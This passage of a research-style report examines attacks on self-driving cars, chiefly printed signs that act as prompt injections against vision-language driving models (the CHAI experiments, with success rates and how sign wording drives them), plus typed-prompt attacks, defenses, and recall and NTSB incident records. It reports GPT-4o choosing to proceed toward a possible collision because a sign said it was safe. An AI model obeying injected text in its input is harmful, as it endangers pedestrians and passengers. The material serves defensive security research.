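| Defense | Test against an attacker who knows of it |
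|---|---|
| LaneGuard | Left to future work |
| LD3 | Attacks on the position and on the camera, but not both at once |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | A gradual attack meant to evade detectors in general |
| Sign databases | No known trial of any kind |
| Aldeen and colleagues' detector | Attacks that keep all inputs consistent are outside its scope |
| *MirrorGuard* | Brighter phantoms, and real objects placed next to them |
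| Sign classifiers trained with a vision-language model | Left to future work |

LaneGuard's published threshold allows large deviations. A false lane that moves steadily sideways by 3.5 m, a full lane width, over the next 20 m produces an area of only 35 m², less than half the threshold. Sato and colleagues expect an attack below the threshold to take longer, giving the driver time to react. They may be right, since a lane-centering system might not follow such a sharp turn at once, but a car at 45 km/h covers 20 m in 1.6 seconds.

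The evidence for LD3 is stronger. Shen and colleagues tested an idealized attack that always stayed below the alarm threshold, and it could not push the car out of its lane. The car also stopped safely when they attacked the lane detector. In the ten simulated drives in *MirrorGuard*, making the phantom brighter did not make the car stop. The defense also removed none of the lidar points from a real car as dark as the phantom when that car stood 3 m away. This second test is as important as the first because a defense that also deleted real cars could be dangerous.

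Researchers disagree about how realistic informed attacks are. *AD²* argues that they may take too much computation to be practical against a system running in real time. But *FlyTrap* (2025), which studies camera systems that follow a moving target, reports that a pattern designed in advance to look consistent across space and time bypasses several defenses of this type. An attacker who uses a printed pattern can do the computing beforehand, so the limits of real-time computation may not protect a car much.

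## Written commands and driving models that read

Stickers and projected signs mislead a car when its software gets the sign wrong. Some newer driving software uses a vision-language model, which a sign can mislead even when the model reads every word correctly. Developers want models that can read signs because a classifier with a fixed list of sign types can't interpret a board that says "Bridge flooded, use Mill Lane". But a model that can follow that board might also follow a sign that a stranger holds up at a crosswalk.

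### How a sign becomes an instruction

A driving system of this kind gives the model a written prompt from the developer, such as a question about which actions are safe, together with camera images. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual structure as

answer = L(V(images), T(prompt))

V turns the images into numbers, T does the same for the prompt, and the language model L combines them and writes the answer. V and T use a shared numerical space, so the model can connect the word "pedestrian" in the prompt with a person in the image. V also maps words in the image into this space. The formula doesn't distinguish the developer's instructions from words on a wall, so the model has to rely on its training to tell them apart.

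*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem trust boundary confusion. Developers of chat software can at least separate their own instructions from text that arrives from the web, but a car can't treat all outside text as untrusted because it must obey traffic signs.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) attributes the failure to the authority the software gives to text. A more robust classifier would fix the problem when stickers make it read a stop sign as a speed limit, but better reading doesn't help when a model correctly reads "proceed" and wrongly acts on it, and may even make things worse. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their attack carried over to new images better with one model than another because that model recognized text better.

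Researchers had already found that written words can override a model's recognition of objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, recounts that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, identified objects by the handwritten labels stuck to them. It also cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) applied the idea to driving and warned about signs changed from "stop" to "go faster". In these cases the words mostly make the model misidentify what is there, whereas a written command can work even if the model has identified everything in the scene correctly.

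A map protects less against written commands than against false traffic lights. Apollo looks for traffic lights only where the map shows them, but a vision-language model that receives the whole image can read words anywhere in it, including on a wall or the back of a van.

### The CHAI experiments

Burbano's team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, tested written commands on two drone tasks and on driving. Their method, CHAI, searches for a wording and color scheme that make the model select the attacker's intended action across several images of a scene.

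The driving test used questions from DriveLM, a research system that makes driving decisions by asking a model about its surroundings. The model received six photos, three facing forward and three facing back, and answered nine questions about the objects in view, how they were likely to move and which actions were safe. It then chose a high-level action such as braking or turning left. The team used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, without training either for driving.

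The photos came from real drives in the nuScenes dataset, although some accounts call these scenes simulated. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* also says the team used real driving photos. The researchers chose scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision and added the signs digitally. They ran the model on each unaltered scene eleven times and took the most common answer as the correct one. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

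With GPT-4o, 81.8% of CHAI's attacks succeeded on the photos used to design its signs. SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a separate sign for each image, succeeded 47% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. CHAI's signs worked just as well on photos that weren't used to design them, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact view.

The team put a second small vehicle in front of the robot car, so the correct command was to stop. They placed printed signs on or beside that vehicle and photographed the scene with the car's camera in various positions and lighting.

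| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back driving photos | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Held-back driving photos | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the vehicle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the vehicle | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

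The column without the sign shows that InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the held-back photos even when there was no attack. The sign therefore added only about 18 percentage points, and both figures have margins of about 15 points. With GPT-4o, the sign added almost 80 points. A model that picks a dangerous action in a third of unaltered scenes is also unfit to drive even without an attack.

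The words on the sign mattered more than its design. In the scenes where the attacker wanted the car to go forward, GPT-4o obeyed 66% of plain signs with optimized words, 58% of signs with random words and optimized colors, and 84% of signs with both optimized. In one case, DriveLM with GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a "Proceed" sign, but drove on when the team changed only the sign's colors. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the lead researchers, told the university that the team does not understand why.

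In one robot-car test, GPT-4o noted that the car could collide if it moved forward, but chose to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In another example, GPT-4o stopped at a real stop sign, but turned left when the team added a misleading sign to the scene.

Burbano and colleagues describe no map, lidar, radar or separate safety layer in the driving tests. The photos and the questions were the only input, and the model's answer was the final decision. Most real driving software would have something that could contradict the model, even if only automatic emergency braking. The study therefore measures how easily a sign can change one component's answer, not how often a complete car would drive into a crosswalk.

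The models are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the driving test with newer ones or with models trained to drive. Burbano and colleagues leave testing models trained to drive to future work.

### When the model's decisions move the car

Answering questions about recorded photos is an open-loop test, because the answer doesn't affect what the model sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model's decision moves the car, which changes the next image. *ICR-Drive* (2026) argues that language-driven cars need closed-loop tests because small misunderstandings can add up over a route. The model can also correct a mistake in such a test. If the car starts toward a pedestrian, it soon gets a closer view of her, and the model may change its answer.

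CHAI's only simulated closed-loop test used a drone that had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without an attack, it always landed on the clear roof. When the team put a "Safe to land" sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its view changed throughout the descent. UC Santa Cruz says the robot car drove itself through the halls of a university building, but the success rates in the table come from photos.

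No known published test puts a misleading, readable sign in front of a driving model in closed loop. In the closest test, *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) altered the typed instructions given to Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which write out a short piece of reasoning and plan a path. They ran 50 recorded scenes in a simulator and, at each step, randomly changed capital letters, scrambled words or added typos without changing the instructions' meaning. The car's path became markedly worse in up to 72% of runs, and the content of the reasoning changed in up to 62%. Collisions and wrong-lane driving also increased.

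That experiment shows that text can steer a simulated car, but the text came through a channel that the model is supposed to follow. Text on a printed sign has to reach the model through the camera. Typed text is also easier to defend against. Simple rules that cleaned it up removed much of the problem, but a spelling filter would not reject a neatly printed "PROCEED".

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found that changes in the model's reasoning were only weakly related to changes in its path. The model could write different reasoning and still drive the same way, or drive differently with almost the same reasoning. CHAI scored the action a model chose in writing, so its success rates may not carry over to a model like Alpamayo, which also produces a path directly.

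Other recent tests leave similar gaps. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used adversarial inputs rather than readable signs. In closed-loop simulation, these lowered the driving score of LMDrive, a language-driven model, by 18.87% on average. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted an order to ignore everything else into a driving model's typed prompt and reports that the model's behavior collapsed completely. An attacker would need access to the car's software or an online service to do this.

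Driving models don't always follow written instructions, even when they should. In *Language2Drive* (2026), three models carried out typed instructions in only 34% to 38% of open-loop cases on one dataset. A model that often fails to follow a passenger's instructions may also fail to follow an attacker's sign, but this is not a reliable defense.

### Why the car can't ignore all text

The simplest defense would be to remove words from the images or reject any instruction that the car can't authenticate. Burbano and colleagues say this works only in closed settings, such as a smart speaker that obeys the members of one household. On a public street, the car may need to obey a road worker it has never encountered, and the law often requires it to follow temporary instructions.

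Chang and colleagues describe three driving scenes that all contain the words "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign guides the car around a roadblock. In the second, it has nothing to do with the car's route, and in the third, following it would send the car over a cliff. The car should obey only the first sign, so a system that always obeys or always rejects the words will get at least one scene wrong.

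Their dataset includes driving, but they compared seven models only on image editing and household tasks. GPT-5 recognized the added text but usually left it out of its plans, even when it was a useful warning. Gemini and Claude followed the text more often, including when it was harmful.

The team's defense uses one model to extract any instructions from the scene, another to judge whether to follow them, and a third to make the plan. With the four commercial models, this system followed 97% to 100% of the helpful texts and at most 3.3% of the misleading ones. With the small open model DeepSeek-VL, it followed only 38% of the helpful texts. The results are promising, but a detour sign is probably harder to judge than a note on a microwave, because a fake sign can look the same as a genuine one.

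### Mobileye's reply

In February 2026, the car website The Drive asked the industry about CHAI. A Mobileye representative quoted in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) said the attack would matter only if a car "solely relied" on one such model for everything from sensing to steering and braking. The representative said Mobileye does not see an issue because it combines several AI models with "mathematically provable safety guardrails."

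Ismail then describes Primary, Guardian and Fallback, Mobileye's system for resolving disagreements. The Primary and Fallback each plan a route. The Guardian checks whether the Primary's plan is safe and feasible, and if it isn't, the system considers the Fallback's. He quotes an example from Mobileye's blog in which the car must decide whether to brake. The camera is the Primary, radar is the Guardian and lidar is the Fallback, and the car does what at least two of them indicate.

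Ismail, the journalist, writes that Mobileye's crowdsourced data would show whether other cars, with or without human drivers, had followed a new sign, and that the system would pay less attention to a sign they had not followed. This is his own account, not a quotation, and he gives no figures for how many cars it takes or how quickly their data arrives.

For braking, the vote should help a great deal. Suppose a sign fools the camera system in 82% of cases, and radar and lidar each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time, independently. The car then makes the wrong choice only if at least two of the three are wrong:

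0.82 × (1 − 0.99²) + 0.18 × 0.01² ≈ 1.6%

If radar missed a standing person 10% of the time, the figure would rise to about 9%. These miss rates are invented, but they show that the benefit depends on how good the other two sensors are, because both have to be right once the sign has fooled the camera.

The vote also works only on things that every sensor can detect. Radar and lidar can detect a person in the road, but not whether a detour is genuine. The Guardian's check has a similar limit, since turning into an empty side street can be safe and still be what the attacker wants.

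Ismail's article reports no test of Mobileye's system against such signs, by the company or anyone else. The article also says CHAI shows that a sign can push a car past its redundant safety measures. This overstates the danger, because the tested systems had no such measures.

### Three signs

The reply can be checked by reasoning through three cases.

| Case | Map | Driving history | Obstacle detection |
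|---|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" sign, people on the crosswalk | Shows the crosswalk, but not who is on it | Little help | Decisive, if it can overrule the model |
| False detour | Helps if the detour leads somewhere illegal or impassable | Helps once other cars have passed | Helps a little if the road ahead is visibly clear |
| Genuine detour, one hour old | Out of date | Helps if enough cars have passed | Helps if the closure is in view |

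At the crosswalk, the map lets the software expect pedestrians. The driving history doesn't help, because most cars cross when nobody is there, and it might even suggest that driving through is normal. The car can instead rely on lidar and radar to detect anyone in the crosswalk. No genuine sign requires a car to hit someone, so the designer can let obstacle detection override any text. The survey of embodied agents recommends this kind of limit, in which the software defines what a text may change and whether it can affect safety rules. Mobileye's argument is strong here, provided its guardrails work as described.

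A false detour is harder to detect with a map. Ismail imagines someone raising a sign that directs robotaxis the wrong way into a one-way street. A current map would show the street's direction, so the car could refuse. But a genuine detour at roadworks may also send traffic along the wrong side of the road, and a car that always refused would get stuck there. If the false sign points to a street that traffic may enter in that direction, the map gives no reason to refuse.

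Other drivers are the best evidence in this case. Suppose 99 of every 100 unexpected detour signs are genuine, and that 10% of drivers go straight on past a genuine one, perhaps because they live there, while 70% go straight on past a fake. The odds that the sign is genuine fall by a factor of seven with each car that goes straight on. The probability that it is genuine is about 93% after one such car, 67% after two and 22% after three.

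The first car to reach a sign has no evidence of how other drivers responded to it, and an attacker who holds up a board for a minute may need to fool only one car. Driverless cars that use the same model would probably all follow a false sign, so the software should count only the responses of human drivers. Those responses don't help if the sign is addressed to driverless cars, because people would ignore it whether or not it was genuine.

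With the genuine detour, the map is wrong and counts against the sign. On a busy road, the driving history should help after an hour, because the traces would show cars turning off and none coming through. On a quiet street there may be no data. If a car that shares its data passes every two hours on average, at random, there is a 61% chance that none has passed in the hour since the crew put up the sign. The software must not treat this lack of data as evidence that drivers ignored the sign. A rule that gives less weight to every new sign that no car has followed yet would make the first car drive up to the barrier.

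Obstacle detection would then stop the car at the barrier, but it couldn't determine which way the car should go. If the closure is around a bend, the first car can't distinguish a genuine detour from a false one that uses ordinary streets. Following the sign is probably the better choice as long as the car keeps checking the new route for people, obstacles and dead ends, since a false detour of this kind usually adds a few minutes. An attacker could still use the sign to divert a particular passenger, and neither the map nor the lidar would prevent that.

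### Are such models driving cars now?

Public statements only partly settle whether production cars use driving models that read text. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. The source may be right, but one person can't vouch for every carmaker, and the statement dates from February 2026. A representative of Mobileye, the only developer Ismail's article quotes by name, said the company uses several AI models but did not say whether any of them reads text in the scene.

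Developers are clearly moving toward driving models that can read. Nvidia built the Alpamayo family specifically for driving, and *DrivingBench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose vision-language models can drive a real Toyota Corolla. Neither is evidence that carmakers sell cars controlled by such models.

The word "solely" also allows for a model that advises the rest of the software. The model might report that a road is closed or that a worker is waving the car through, and a conventional planner would then choose the path. The planner could reject a path that would hit a person, but it would have much less basis for rejecting a false road closure, because the model is there to supply information that the other sensors can't.

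## What public roads have shown

Driverless taxis already encounter real closed roads, unexpected signs and human instructions like those that researchers imitate, and official documents describe some of the mistakes the cars have made in responding to them. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must write and file a recall report with NHTSA, even if a software update can fix the defect. Most of the cases here come from Waymo's filings, but the NTSB independently investigated one of them, a fatal crash.

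These failures come from a large amount of driving. In May 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026), and had data from 170 million driverless miles.

### A pole with no edge around it

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

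- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Software needs such an estimate to treat a pole differently from a plastic bag. The sensors had therefore detected the pole, but the software treated it as fairly harmless. An edge on the map would have kept the car away regardless of the score. The map and the perception software both understated the danger, so there was no conflict between them.

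If the map and the perception software each failed at one pole in 100, and the failures were independent, both would fail at only one pole in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent. When a pole is set directly in the pavement, without a curb, a mapmaker has no obvious edge to draw, and perception software may also find the pole harder to interpret. This is a guess, since Waymo gave no cause in the filing.

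Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and 16 days after the crash all 672 affected cars had the new versions. The filing lists both as recalled components. The mapping work was meant to ensure that the map met Waymo's own specifications near poles, so the old map apparently did not. It seems to have been inadequate without any change in the street, whereas much of the concern about stored maps is that they go out of date.

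### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the map contained road markings, curbs, traffic signals, signs and buildings, and the software continually compared it with sensor data to verify the car's position. The system reported no sensor failures on the trip.

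Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It used an object's class to predict its movement, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road.

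These expectations depend on where the lanes and crosswalks are. The software presumably got those locations from the map, although the report doesn't state this. If so, the map was accurate. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south, according to the NTSB's final report. But a one-day count found 66 pedestrians on a stretch of about 500 feet, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. The median had signs telling people to use the crosswalk, but also a brick pattern that looked like a path. A map of crosswalks shows where people should cross, which is weaker evidence of where they will.

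The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 48 m away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. Uber limited the braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. But the software still predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, and didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for a second to verify the hazard, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The operator, who should have intervened, had been looking down toward her phone.

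The crosswalk rule was therefore only one of several causes, and perhaps not the main one. The NTSB's automation report says that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, but that the software could predict a person's path from their observed speed if it continually classified them as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, software with this and other changes recognized the woman from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. None of the technical changes that the NTSB lists involve the map.

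### Floodwater on an open road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Los Angeles Times reported that this happened in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed but drove on.

In Phoenix the software had misjudged the pole, but here it detected the danger and still responded wrongly. Slowing down gave the sensors more time, but a slower car can still lose control in deep water.

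Waymo's interim fix on the same day restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, partly by changing the maps its cars use. The map could keep a car away from water that its software might not handle properly, but only where Waymo had anticipated a flood. The first restrictions were apparently not enough. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

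### Closed lanes that cars entered

Roadworks show whether a car obeys a genuine sign that contradicts its map. On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars did not recognize the signs. It calls the works "pre-planned" but doesn't state whether the map contained the closures. If it didn't, the software had no conflict to detect, because the map showed the ramp as open and the cars hadn't recognized the signs.

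On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, better sign recognition alone would not have kept the cars out. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights.

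The incidents also came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. If a shared map had counted each car's passage as evidence that the lane was open, the seven Bay Area cars would have provided seven wrong reports with much the same cause.

By June 29 Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance. The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury.

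California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Its reasons included an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids these mistakes without requiring the software to recognize a traffic cone, but it also rules out every freeway trip they would have driven safely.

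### Dark signals and human instructions

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops. A map that records signals is useful in this situation, because at night a junction with unlit signals can look like one that never had any. Waymo's maps include signals, but its account of the outage doesn't mention the maps, so we can only infer that they helped. If the software did use the map, it had to combine the map's record of a signal with camera images showing no lit lamps, because the map couldn't show that the power was off.

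This worked at thousands of junctions but not everywhere. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over and park, then sent them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic.

Police officers took over some of the dark junctions and directed traffic by hand. Waymo's second recall of November 2026 concerned such directions. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer but something then temporarily blocked the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped, lost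 sight of the officer and moved off too soon.

Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on while its red lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

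Sign memory alone would not solve this problem. Three of the production cars in the rooftop tests still had a sign in memory a minute after it disappeared, which is reasonable because real signs rarely move. But when an officer disappears from view, she may have finished directing traffic or may be hidden behind a truck. The car can drive into crossing traffic if it drops her instruction too soon, and it blocks the junction if it keeps the instruction too long. The software could wait until the officer waves the car on, or until the sensors have a clear view of where she stood and detect nobody there.

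### Speed limits from two sources

Speed-assistance systems in ordinary cars can compare a speed limit sign with a limit stored in the map, as Tesla's manual describes. This is the closest everyday equivalent of the sign cross-checks that researchers have proposed. The map can also supply limits where there are no signs and help the software ignore a sign that applies only to an exit lane.

Fusion doesn't necessarily make the displayed limit right more often. Suppose the camera's limit is wrong on 5% of road stretches and the map's on 8%. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, 1,000 stretches would give these results:

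| Rule | Wrong limit | Limit too high |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | 50 | 25 |
| Follow the map | 80 | 40 |
| Use the lower limit | 65 | 1 |
| Always pick the correct source if there is one | 4 | about 2 |

The rates are invented, but they show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Using the lower limit produces more errors than following the camera alone, but it almost never gives a limit that is too high. No software can fully follow the last rule, because it would have to know which source was right.

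The sources would also disagree on at least 122 of the 1,000 stretches even without an attack. If someone had altered one sign in 100,000, that sign would cause one disagreement among more than 12,000, so nearly all the alarms would be false, as with LaneGuard.

To replace the invented rates, a test would have to measure the camera, the map and the combined system separately on the same roads, and distinguish speed limits that are too high from those that are too low. It would still measure only ordinary errors, not attacks.

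Crash reports may not show where a car got a speed limit. In Tempe, 9.9 seconds before the impact, the Uber car began to accelerate from 35 mph to 45 mph because the speed limit had increased. The car's map contained signs and its forward camera could recognize them, but neither NTSB report identifies the source of the new limit.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these recall filings or NTSB reports attributes an incident to a false or altered sign. This is weak evidence about attacks, partly because the documents contain so little information about the maps.

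| Case | Stored data at the place | Sensor data | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix pole | No hard edge around the pole | A pole with a low damage score | Hit the pole |
| Tempe pedestrian | Probably lanes and no crosswalk | An object whose class kept changing | Continued until it was too late |
| San Antonio flood | Not reported | Possibly impassable water | Slowed, then drove on |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Not reported | Signs that the software didn't recognize | Entered the works |
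| Bay Area lane closures | Not reported | Not reported in detail | Drove between the cones |
| San Francisco dark signals | Probably a signal | Signals with no lit lamp | Mostly treated them as four-way stops |

Only the pole filing states what the map lacked at the place where the car went wrong. Waymo entered "not reported" as the cause of the defect in that filing and left the field blank in the filings on floods and construction zones. The filings describe what the cars did, but usually not how the software weighed the map against the sensors.

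An attack could also pass for an ordinary error. If stickers hid a stop sign from the camera, the car's records would show no detection, just as if the software had missed an unaltered sign. To tell the difference, someone would have to examine the recorded images or find the stickers before anyone removed them. In the Tempe case, Uber gave investigators a detailed data set and a playback of the sensor data, but that investigation followed a woman's death. Investigators may never look that closely at a car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything.

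Recall filings also leave out successes, because a map that defeats a false sign leads to no crash or recall. If a map and a camera disagreed 1,000 times and the software chose correctly 990 times, the public might hear about a few of the other ten. The filings can show how a cross-check fails, but not how often it works. Developers have the records to calculate that rate, since their cars can log disagreements that end harmlessly.

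Even proof that no false sign had ever caused a crash would be weak evidence that the cars can handle false signs, because the number of crashes also depends on how many people put up such signs. With no such crashes in 170 million miles, the true rate would probably be below one in 57 million miles, by the statistical rule of three. But if nobody had put up a false sign on those roads, that rate would not show how the cars would respond to one.

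The Phoenix collision required four conditions that rarely occur together by chance, but an attacker can look for a place where some of them already hold and try to create the rest. In each of its filings on the pole, the flood and the construction zones, the company estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, so someone who finds a weakness in one car may well be able to exploit it across the whole fleet until the company corrects it.
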